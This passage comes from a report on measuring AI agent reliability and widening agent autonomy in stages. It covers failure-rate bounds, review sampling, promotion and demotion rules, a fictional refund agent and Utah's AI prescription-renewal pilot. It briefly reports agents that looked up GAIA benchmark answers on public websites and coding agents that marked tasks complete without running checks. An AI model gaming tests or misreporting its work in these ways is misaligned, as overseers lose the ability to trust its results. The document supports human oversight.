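*S* = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 tasks out of 100, twice with low severity, once with medium and once with high. The average severity is 0.5, so *S* = 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. An agent with eight low-severity violations in 100 tasks also scores 0.98, although the first agent may have deleted a customer's records and the second made only minor errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. A deployer can replace the severity weights with estimated losses in dollars.

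Reliability improved much less than accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though there were moderate gains on τ-bench. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, two agents that completed 71.5% and 74.7% of the tasks had outcome consistency of 0.70 and 0.64, while six agents that completed only 20% to 35% scored between 0.58 and 0.72.

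Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. Failing every time counts as consistent, and most models' robustness scores were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve. The separate results are more useful to a deployer than the overall score. Most models coped well with tool faults, but they lost 4% to 24% of their accuracy when the request was rephrased. The most accurate model's confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures (AUROC 0.54).

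Better models would make all this unnecessary if they always succeeded, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

### Succeeding every time

A company that automates a task will usually repeat it many times, so an agent's chance of succeeding on all of *k* attempts also matters. As with the steps of a long task, that chance is *p*<sup>*k*</sup> if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. *Bank-World* (2026) shows how to estimate it from eight recorded attempts. If *c* of them succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the eight attempts. With seven successes, the estimate is 21/28 = 75% for two attempts, 50% for four and 0% for all eight.

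*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on each of its tasks. The last column below shows what the result would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | All eight succeed | All eight, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 0.005% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 0.004% |

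Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than 5% because it succeeded every time on 44% of the tasks. It never succeeded on 13% and sometimes succeeded on the remaining 43%. This last group is the most difficult for a deployer, because one success on such a task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but only Gemini has a set of tasks that it completed every time. A company could look for what those tasks have in common and give Gemini autonomy only on tasks of that kind, but it would have no similar basis for giving Kimi K3 autonomy.

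Rankings can also change when agents repeat each task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single attempt (58.3%) but second for success on all 20 (46.9%). Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time.

### The rule of three

These benchmarks compare models, but the company needs to know the error rate on its own work. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

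(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

A run of 1,000 clean trials supports an error rate below 0.3%. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. The 0.3% bound means that an agent with an error rate of 0.3% or more would get through 1,000 trials without an error at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on what the company believed before the trials.

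If there is one error, the company has to find the rate at which zero or one error would happen only 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the exact calculation for any number of failures. For large *n*, the bounds are approximately:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Bound for 1,000 trials | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 0.47% | 1,580 |
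| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 0.63% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 10.51/*n* | 1.05% | 3,500 |

In the earlier example, rebookings were worth automating if fewer than 0.5% went wrong. After a pilot of 1,000 tasks, the company could therefore accept at most one error. Requiring zero errors would reject many good agents, since an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 37% chance of making none. Allowing one error raises its chance of passing to 74%. With 2,000 tasks, the company could accept up to four errors, and the same agent would pass about 95% of the time.

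The company has to set the number of trials and permitted errors in advance. Suppose it plans 1,000 trials and then, after finding one error, extends the pilot to 1,580 because the table seems to allow it. An agent with an error rate of 0.3% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Starting again after each failed pilot is worse. If the company makes a small fix each time but the error rate stays at 0.3%, the agent has a 40% chance of at least one error-free pilot in ten.

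Only trials in which the agent would have acted alone count towards a claim about acting alone. If the assistant passed 400 of its 1,000 trial cases to staff, the company has 600 relevant trials, and the bound is 0.5%. *READY or Not* (2026) uses this approach. It chooses a confidence threshold on one set of cases, applies the same threshold to a separate set of 375, and calculates the success rate on the cases above it. Choosing the threshold and measuring success on the same cases would make the agent look better than it is.

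### Why testing cannot rule out very rare failures

At 100,000 rebookings a year, the 300,000 clean trials would take the company three years. Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They showed that if a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and an assessor brings no earlier beliefs about it, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

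*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who starts with a strong belief that the program is safe could be confident after less testing, but most of that confidence would come from the initial belief, which needs its own evidence.

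Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long. Tests tend to find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take longer to appear. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies similar calculations to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

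Estimating a rate precisely takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By the same formula, the travel company would need about 96,000 trials to estimate an error rate of 0.1% to within 20%, but it could show that its rate is below 0.1% with 3,000 error-free trials.

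### What breaks the inference

The rule of three gives a bound only for the kinds of case that the trials included. Suppose a booking assistant makes no errors in 1,000 pilot trials, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the pilot covered only refundable tickets and 5% of later customers have non-refundable ones, the assistant could get all of those wrong. The upper bound on the overall error rate is then 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. The rule also applies to subgroups within the pilot. If 50 of the 1,000 trials involved families travelling together, the bound for families is about 6%.

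An agent's benchmark score may differ from its performance on questions outside the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs the generalized figure.

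Trials can also be easier than later use because the agent can look up the answers. Some agents in the Princeton project found GAIA's answers on public websites, so the researchers had to block those sites. A company that tests an agent on last year's bookings could make a similar mistake if the database already shows how staff resolved them.

Running 100 cases ten times each produces 1,000 trials, but if their errors are correlated, they may be worth far fewer. If the outcome depends entirely on the case, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, 11 of 13 agents failed to get any task of one type right on all three attempts. More attempts at the same tasks would mostly have repeated the same failures. New cases are usually worth more than repeats, and they should come from different days and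 kinds of customer.

A trial may have no recorded errors only because nobody looked carefully, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns about drug trials. If reviewers notice a share *d* of all errors, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.6% if reviewers catch half of the errors, and 2.2% if they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. The company can estimate *d* by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

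The answers used to grade agents can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Agents scored better on both accuracy and calibration on the corrected set. The errors had made agents that were confident and right look overconfident.

A log that records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic safety claims, even when the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The travel company should likewise record whether each error was a wrong cancellation or an unnecessary question, along with the versions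 of the model and tools.

A calculation can't reveal most of these problems. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical bounds of this sort and warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

### How much a sample of reviews can show

After the pilot, staff may review only some of the assistant's work. If they review a random 10% of cases, they will see an error that happens once in 1,000 cases only once in 10,000 cases on average. At 100,000 rebookings a year, that is about once every five weeks, and by then the assistant will have made the error about ten times. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, the average wait doubles.

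Those are averages, so the wait can be longer. To have a 95% chance that a reviewer sees at least one such error, the company needs about 30,000 cases, or nearly four months of work. By then, the error would have affected around 30 customers.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases reviewed, not the percentage. Reviewing 1,000 random cases and finding no errors gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate, whether the cases came from 10,000 bookings or a million. So a busy company can review a smaller share and still learn the overall rate, but it will miss more individual errors.

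A purely random sample is a poor way to monitor rare, serious actions. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases involve an irreversible action and staff have time to review 1,000 cases. A random sample would include about 20 of the 200, and finding no errors in them would put an upper bound of about 14% on their error rate. If staff instead review all 200 and find no errors, the bound for similar future cases falls to about 1.5%, and they still have time to review 800 of the other 9,800 cases.

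The company then has to calculate a separate rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of the work. Otherwise, the extra reviews of difficult cases will make the assistant look worse than it is. Picking cases that seem suspicious has the same effect, so although it is a good way to find errors, the company also needs a random sample to estimate the rate.

### When the model or a tool changes

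The 1,000 clean trials are evidence about one combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and customers. A new model may misread requests that the old one understood. A small change to a tool can also matter, for example if a search starts returning only the first matching flight. New reviewers may catch more or fewer errors, even though the error rate stays the same.

Old evidence should get partial weight after each change, since discarding it would be wasteful and counting it in full would be unsafe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to do this. In its example, a self-driving car has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, then under the paper's assumptions 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace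 about 120 summer ones.

That ratio depends on the assumptions and shouldn't be applied to agents. The car's software also stays the same in the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates for later work. Old trials should probably count for even less when an agent's model changes, because the change could affect almost any decision.

A more efficient check is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine those where the results differ. If the new model fixes twelve errors and introduces three, it is better on average, but staff should review the three closely before letting it act alone. If one of the three involves an irreversible action that the old model always got right, the better average may not make up for that error.

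Replacing the model also limits how rare a failure anyone can test for. The company would need three years to collect 300,000 trials without a failure, and it would probably replace the model several times before then. It could keep the old model until the trials were finished, but it would give up improvements that might prevent other errors.

### What can add to the number of trials

*Hard cases.* Suppose one request in 1,000 involves two passengers with the same name. A random sample of 1,000 trials will include about one. The company could instead write 300 such cases. If the assistant handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for this kind of request is 1%, so same-name mix-ups should affect fewer than one request in 100,000 overall. Showing this with random trials would take 300,000 trials. The shortcut works only if the written cases resemble real ones and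 the company knows roughly how common they are. It also doesn't help with problems nobody has thought of.

A company can also test an assistant with *injected faults*, such as making a booking tool time out or return "submitted" instead of "confirmed" far more often than in normal use. The company can then see whether the assistant checks the reservation before trying again. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test plan for agents that manage networks, replays the same faults against different designs so that any difference in damage comes from the design and not from luck. Like hard cases, injected faults show how an agent responds to a problem but not how often the problem occurs.

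Limiting the loss an agent's error can cause reduces the evidence needed to give it more autonomy. If a correct rebooking saves $5 and an error costs *L* dollars, the agent breaks even at an error rate of about 5/*L*. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that takes about 3*L*/5 trials without an error.

| Cost of an error | Break-even error rate | Clean trials needed |
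|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1 in 60 | 180 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Reducing the largest possible loss from $10,000 to $300 strengthens the company's case as much as 5,820 extra clean trials would, and is probably much cheaper. However, the limit has to cover the whole loss, and a $300 cap on refunds doesn't limit what a customer loses by missing a wedding.

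A company can sometimes argue from the system's design instead of running more trials. If the assistant has no tool or credential that can delete customer records, the company needs to show that this restriction works, rather than run 300,000 trials to show that the assistant rarely deletes them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that mathematical proofs apply to a description of a system, not to the system in the real world. At PocketOS, for example, the test environment was supposed to be separate from the live one but wasn't.

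Adding a second check also helps less than one would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. Suppose the assistant and an automatic reviewer each fail on 1% of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one case in 10,000. But if all the failures fall in the hardest 10% of cases, where each independently fails 10% of the time, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs also tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

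A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini show that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, an assessor with no prior beliefs should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight dependable models from one company, the probability that the ninth will be dependable is 90%, assuming the new model is comparable to the old ones.

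The company doesn't have to justify years of unsupervised work at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for a new aircraft type. Regulators first need enough confidence to cover six months of flying by the few aircraft then in service, and those months supply evidence for the next, larger period. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to trials instead of hours, shows that after 1,000 clean rebookings there is a 91% chance that the next 100 will also be clean, but only a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. The same trials can therefore justify a small increase in autonomy while being far too few to justify a large one.

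## Moving from one stage to the next, and back

A company that widens an agent's autonomy in small steps has to decide beforehand what each step permits and what would reverse it. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance with allied agencies that tells organisations to start with low-risk tasks before expanding autonomy, according to TechInformed. For the travel company's assistant, a full sequence could look like this:

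| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence | Advance when | Retreat when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Look up records and log the change it would make | Handle every request as usual, without seeing the log | How often the logged change was right | Errors stay below a preset limit and none is severe | It keeps proposing a severe error (stop and redesign) |
| Proposals carried out by a person | Draft changes, with no tools that write | Check each draft and make the change themselves | Drafts that staff edit or discard, and why | Staff rarely need to edit, and they notice planted errors | Edits become common, or staff copy drafts without checking |
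| Action after approval | Make the exact change that someone approved | Approve or reject each change | Rejections, planted errors caught, changes that did not take effect | Few proposals are wrong, and staff have tested the undo | A wrong change gets through, or a tool misbehaves |
| Action with later review | Make reversible changes below a spending limit | Review every change while they can still undo it | Error rate, and time taken to find and undo errors | The error rate stays low over a longer run | Errors pass the limit, or reviews miss the undo deadline |
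| Unattended action within limits | Make the same changes and pass everything else to staff | Review a random sample and all complaints | Error rate in the sample | New evidence supports widening one limit | One severe error, too many small ones, or a new model, tool or kind of customer |

A stage's name is too vague to enforce. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and IT systems, and defines each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read, which it may use to write, and which checks it can't bypass. If the travel company can't list these for "action with later review", it hasn't yet decided what that stage permits.

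Although a person checks every change in both cases, proposals that staff carry out and actions that staff approve should be separate stages. The agent's own tool call runs only in the second, so the first can't reveal a fault in the call. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows, makes a similar distinction. Its "staged" mode previews what a workflow would do, which is enough when the main risk is poor judgement. Its "shadow evaluation" lets the workflow write to a safe copy, which tests things like permissions and simultaneous runs. Shadow evaluation differs from shadow mode as described here and in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the new system changes nothing.

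GitHub also recommends saving each prediction when the decision is made and recording who made any later correction. If staff move a booking two days after the assistant proposed it, the assistant may have been wrong, or the customer may have changed plans.

In the approval stage, the company needs evidence about its staff as well as the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the policy allows. It recommends measuring how long approvals take, how often approvers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors.

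*READY or Not* explains that in the last stage, how much work the agent can do alone depends on how well the harness picks out doubtful cases.

### What should earn a promotion

The simplest evidence is how often people correct the agent. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base a promotion rule on this. Their agent has a separate tier for each skill. It starts by observing, then drafts in a sandbox, then drafts for approval, and finally acts alone. A person decides when the observation period ends. For each later promotion, Weber and Taneja divide the agent's outputs into successive windows and calculate a correction rate for each:

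*ρ* = outputs that a person corrected / all outputs in the window.

The agent moves up only if all of these are true:

- *ρ* is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- *ρ* is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality scorer, if the deployer has a validated one.
- A person authorises the promotion.

Requiring *ρ* to fall makes little sense for an agent that is already good. If nobody corrected anything in either window, *ρ* has not fallen and the agent stays where it is. With windows of 50 outputs and a steady correction rate of 2%, an agent would meet this condition only by chance, about 35% of the time. The fixed limit alone would probably work better. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a different weakness, which is that corrections also become rare when reviewers stop checking carefully. They recommend planting occasional errors.

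Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, relies more on outcomes. The paper describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud network, with five levels that run from giving advice to refining their own procedures. To move up, an agent has to meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period:

- the share of incidents it resolves correctly without help
- the average time to resolve an incident
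- the share of its actions that were wrong or unnecessary
- how often the system automatically reverses its changes
- how often people overrule it

The agent has to meet every threshold, so speed can't make up for wrong repairs. This approach is poorly suited to the top level, because an agent that changes its own procedures may no longer behave as it did when it built its record.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes counting a coding agent's task as complete only if an independent check, such as a test, ran after the last edit. In 45 sessions by one developer, an estimated 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without such a check. Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, but only 136 (42%) had such a check. The paper would require 95% of completed items to have one before letting agents build on each other's work unsupervised. However, its prototype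 records that a test ran but not whether it passed, so an agent could reach 95% with failing tests.

Evidence can also stop applying after a promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent evaluated in normal markets. In a market crash, the evaluation is still genuine, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. Shajari's prototype let an agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market entered unfamiliar conditions, the prototype let the agent only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It restored the original permissions when the market returned to familiar conditions.

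In another test, Shajari applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy again ended live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. So even with good evidence, how much autonomy an agent should have also depends on how much risk the company accepts.

### How much of this anyone has tested

| Design | Evidence so far | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A trial with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which a language model scored the quality of the outputs | Any promotion or demotion between tiers |
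| Malik | Production use, in which agents resolved over 90% of well-understood incidents alone and made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases | The thresholds, the number of incidents, or a comparison with other ways of deploying |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Analysis of 45 coding sessions, and a prototype that records checks | The autonomy levels and their conditions |
| Shajari | Simulated trading, in which the prototype reduced and restored an agent's authority | Gradual promotion, or use with a real broker |
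| GitHub | None (guidance only) | The whole sequence |

Malik's system is the only one of these designs with reported results from production. The results are encouraging, but they can't show how much the staging contributed. None of this work shows that passing a promotion test predicts good performance at the next stage, which is what a deployer most needs to know. Bilal and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey, with fairly strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

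### One level per task or one per agent

If each task has its own autonomy level, the company can automate the refundable flights that the assistant handles well and leave group bookings to staff. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a harness setting that deployers can adjust for each task and tool.

The drawback of setting a separate level for each kind of task is that it takes more evidence. If a promotion requires 1,000 trials, ten kinds of task require 10,000, and a kind that comes up twice a week would take almost ten years to reach 1,000. Setting one level for the whole agent pools the evidence and is easier for staff to remember. It also avoids sorting requests by kind, which can go wrong if the agent does the sorting.

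For promotion, it is usually better to give the agent a separate level for each type of task, provided that the harness can identify the task from facts such as the ticket type or the amount. For demotion, it makes sense to use both separate levels and a level for the whole system. In Malik's design, too many failures in one category of incident lower the agent's level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, which suggests a shared cause such as a faulty model, the whole system can go back to giving advice.

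### Who decides on a promotion

People often move an agent to the next stage because they have come to trust it. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers began by approving every edit and command, then switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. Their confidence may have been justified, but it isn't a measurement of how often the agent was wrong. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may show that they are safe to automate. Such approvals are weak evidence unless someone has checked that the approvers were paying attention, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

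Malik's framework includes automatic promotion based on measured error rates. This holds every agent to the same standard and makes decisions less subject to pressure to cut costs. But a formula includes only what somebody thought to measure. A manager may know, for instance, that an agent earned its good record in a month with no storms and therefore no mass cancellations. Someone should also be accountable for the decision to promote an agent.

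A good compromise is to let a manager refuse a promotion that the numbers support, but not grant one without that support. The agent shouldn't decide on its own promotion either. In Shajari's design, it may ask for more authority but can't judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Why retreat should be faster than advance

Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise each promotion, but their system demotes agents automatically. This makes sense because demoting a good agent by mistake wastes some staff time, whereas leaving a bad one in place lets it keep making errors.

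The argument for a slower retreat is that even a good agent makes occasional errors. If the company demotes the assistant after any error in a set of 100 tasks, an assistant with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of demotion in each set. If the company waits for three errors, that chance falls to 1.4%, and the company still has an 88% chance of catching an assistant whose error rate has risen to 5%. So it is reasonable to wait for several small errors before demoting the assistant, but one severe error should be enough.

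A sudden demotion also gives staff more work, perhaps on the day of a storm, so the company needs enough trained people to run the lower stage. If moving the agent back one stage contains the harm, the company should usually do that instead of switching it off. Shajari suggests a waiting period before restoring autonomy, so that an agent doesn't keep moving back and forth between stages.

Moving an agent back a stage has to affect work in progress too. If 40 approved changes are waiting in a queue when the company demotes the assistant, they shouldn't run just because someone approved them earlier. Shajari's prototype numbers each version of an agent's authority and rejects actions approved under an old number. In a test, the prototype stopped an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker.

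### What should reopen a stage

When the model, a tool or the group of users changes, the earlier trials become weaker evidence, so at least some of the work should go back a stage. Shajari describes three possible responses. The company can restrict selected consequential actions until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all permissions if the old tests explicitly covered the change.

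A new model calls for the strictest response because it can affect every task. The travel company could replay recorded cases in shadow mode and then require approval for a short period. When a tool changes, only the tasks that use it need to go back to approval. If the company opens the assistant to a new kind of user, such as secretaries who book for other people, it can start them in shadow mode and keep existing customers at their current stage.

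Some changes happen without a decision by the company. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and document collections change over time. The harness should therefore record the versions in use and automatically lower the agent's level when any of them changes.

Returning the agent to shadow mode after every change would be the safest policy, but it could keep the agent from ever reaching the last stage. This would happen if, for example, the full sequence took four months and the provider replaced the model every three. Smaller changes therefore need a shorter route back to the agent's previous stage. But a better benchmark score isn't a good reason to skip the checks. Zhu and Cai argue that a more capable agent may deserve less authority if people have trouble verifying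 its actions.

### Laboratories and robots

A laboratory can't restore a spilled sample from a backup, and a proposal that nobody carries out can't show whether a robot arm would have spilled it. Zhu and Cai recommend a different sequence for agents that control physical equipment:

1. **Simulation.** The laboratory tests each part of the system on recorded or simulated conditions, including unusual ones.
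2. **Inert materials.** The agent runs the real equipment with harmless materials and conservative limits, while independent instruments measure what happens.
3. **Supervised runs.** The agent carries out a bounded procedure in front of an expert. The laboratory sets the conditions for stopping in advance and repeats the procedure often enough to see the ordinary failures.
4. **Injected faults.** The laboratory makes sensors disagree or puts instruments out of calibration, and checks whether the system recovers.
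5. **Longer unattended operation.** Only now does the laboratory lengthen the unattended periods, add devices or let the agent choose more of the experiment.

Each stage brings back a difficulty that the previous one left out. For example, a simulator may leave out worn parts, and water won't react like the real chemical. The injected faults come before unattended operation because, once the agent runs unattended, there may be nobody in the room to notice a fault.

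Zhu and Cai recommend this sequence but don't report a trial of it. There is some evidence that written tests aren't enough. In 2025, Mandal and colleagues tested agents that operate atomic-force microscopes and found that agents that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

A single autonomy level also describes a laboratory agent poorly. One system may plan new experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another may run day and night on a fixed procedure. The laboratory should therefore set separate limits on how long an agent can run unattended, which equipment it can use and how freely it can choose experiments. Emergency stops should work even if the model or the network fails.

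### A refund agent

A fictional online shop sells kitchenware and wants an agent to handle refunds for returned items. About 100 requests a day are for $50 or less. The agent can't refuse a refund, so it sends staff any request it wouldn't pay. It has already been through shadow mode and a period in which staff carried out its proposals.

| | Action after approval | Action with later review | Unattended action within limits |
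|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $200 per refund, always with approval | $50 per refund and $3,500 a day without approval | $50 per refund and $3,500 a day without approval |
| Staff checks | Every refund before payment | Every refund within 24 hours | 20 random refunds a day, within 24 hours |
| Needed to advance | At most 3 wrong in 1,000 refunds of up to $50 | At most 7 wrong in 3,000 refunds | No further stage planned |

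At every stage, refunds between $50 and $200 need approval, and staff handle anything larger. The agent moves up a stage only if staff also catch at least 36 of 40 planted errors and the finance manager agrees. An agent that pays refunds without approval goes back to the approval stage if it pays the wrong person once, or if three of the last 100 refunds checked were wrong.

If staff notice nine in ten errors, these conditions give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong at the first promotion and fewer than 0.5% at the second. Both rates are low enough for the shop to skip checks. Skipping a check saves $1 of staff time and a wrong refund costs at most $50, so skipping checks saves money as long as fewer than 2% of refunds are wrong.

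The shop doesn't need to find the highest safe spending limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows that a company can reach its desired level of automation without finding the best possible rule, and that a rule is easier to certify when its error rate is well below the company's tolerance. An agent that gets 0.1% of refunds wrong has a 99% chance of meeting the error requirement for the first promotion. An agent that gets 0.8% wrong has only a 7% chance, even though its error rate is also under the 1% limit.

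*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pass a case to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. The shop's harness checks that the warehouse has scanned the returned item instead of relying on the agent's confidence. The shop also relaxes the rule on irreversible actions. The harness holds each payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it, and after that the shop accepts that it may permanently lose up to $50.

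In the approval stage, staff find two errors in the first 1,000 refunds and catch 37 of the 40 planted errors. They practise cancelling held payments, and the manager approves the first promotion. Over the next 3,000 refunds, they find four errors and catch 36 planted ones. The agent now qualifies for the second promotion, but the manager waits until mid-January because many Christmas gifts are returned by people who didn't place the order. The error rate doesn't rise, so the agent moves to unattended action.

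In March the shop starts selling sets of six glasses for $48. When a customer returns one glass, the order tool gives the price of the whole set, so the agent refunds $48 instead of $8. The spending limit doesn't stop this, and because the model and the tool's code haven't changed, nobody has reopened the stage. About ten refunds a day are now $40 too high.

On the first day, staff find two of these in their sample of 20 and cancel them. Late on the second day they find a third, which triggers the demotion. The harness stops all payments still on hold, including the rest of the second day's overpayments. The other eight from the first day had already been paid, so the shop has lost $320. Checking 20 refunds instead of 100 saves $80 a day, so the loss equals four days' savings. If staff had checked only 20 refunds a week, they would have needed about a week and a half to find three errors,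 and the shop would have lost roughly $3,700.

All three errors involve sets. The evidence for ordinary returns still applies, so the manager soon moves ordinary returns back to later review. They can return to unattended action after 700 checked refunds without an error, which takes about eight days. Sets stay in the approval stage. At ten a day, they would take 100 days to reach the 1,000 refunds required for promotion. Fixing the order tool and having the harness block any refund larger than the price of the returned item would be quicker.

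## A staged rollout in practice: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, as part of a staged rollout. Utah law reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product. The office publishes the terms and some of the results, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened.

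### The task and its limits

Doctronic and the state signed the terms in October 2025. They appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
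2. The system reads the drug's name and dose and compares them with Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription, for example with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

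The system can only renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has written. It can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and the agreement limits it to a list of about 190 medicines. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

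Doctronic proposed renewals as a lower-risk place to start. That is fair for much of the drug list, such as vitamins, antihistamines and laxatives, but the list also includes blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, warned that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The worst plausible error is therefore a fatal bleed, perhaps weeks after the renewal. The pilot could have started with vitamins and antihistamines and added blood thinners later.

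### Three phases of review

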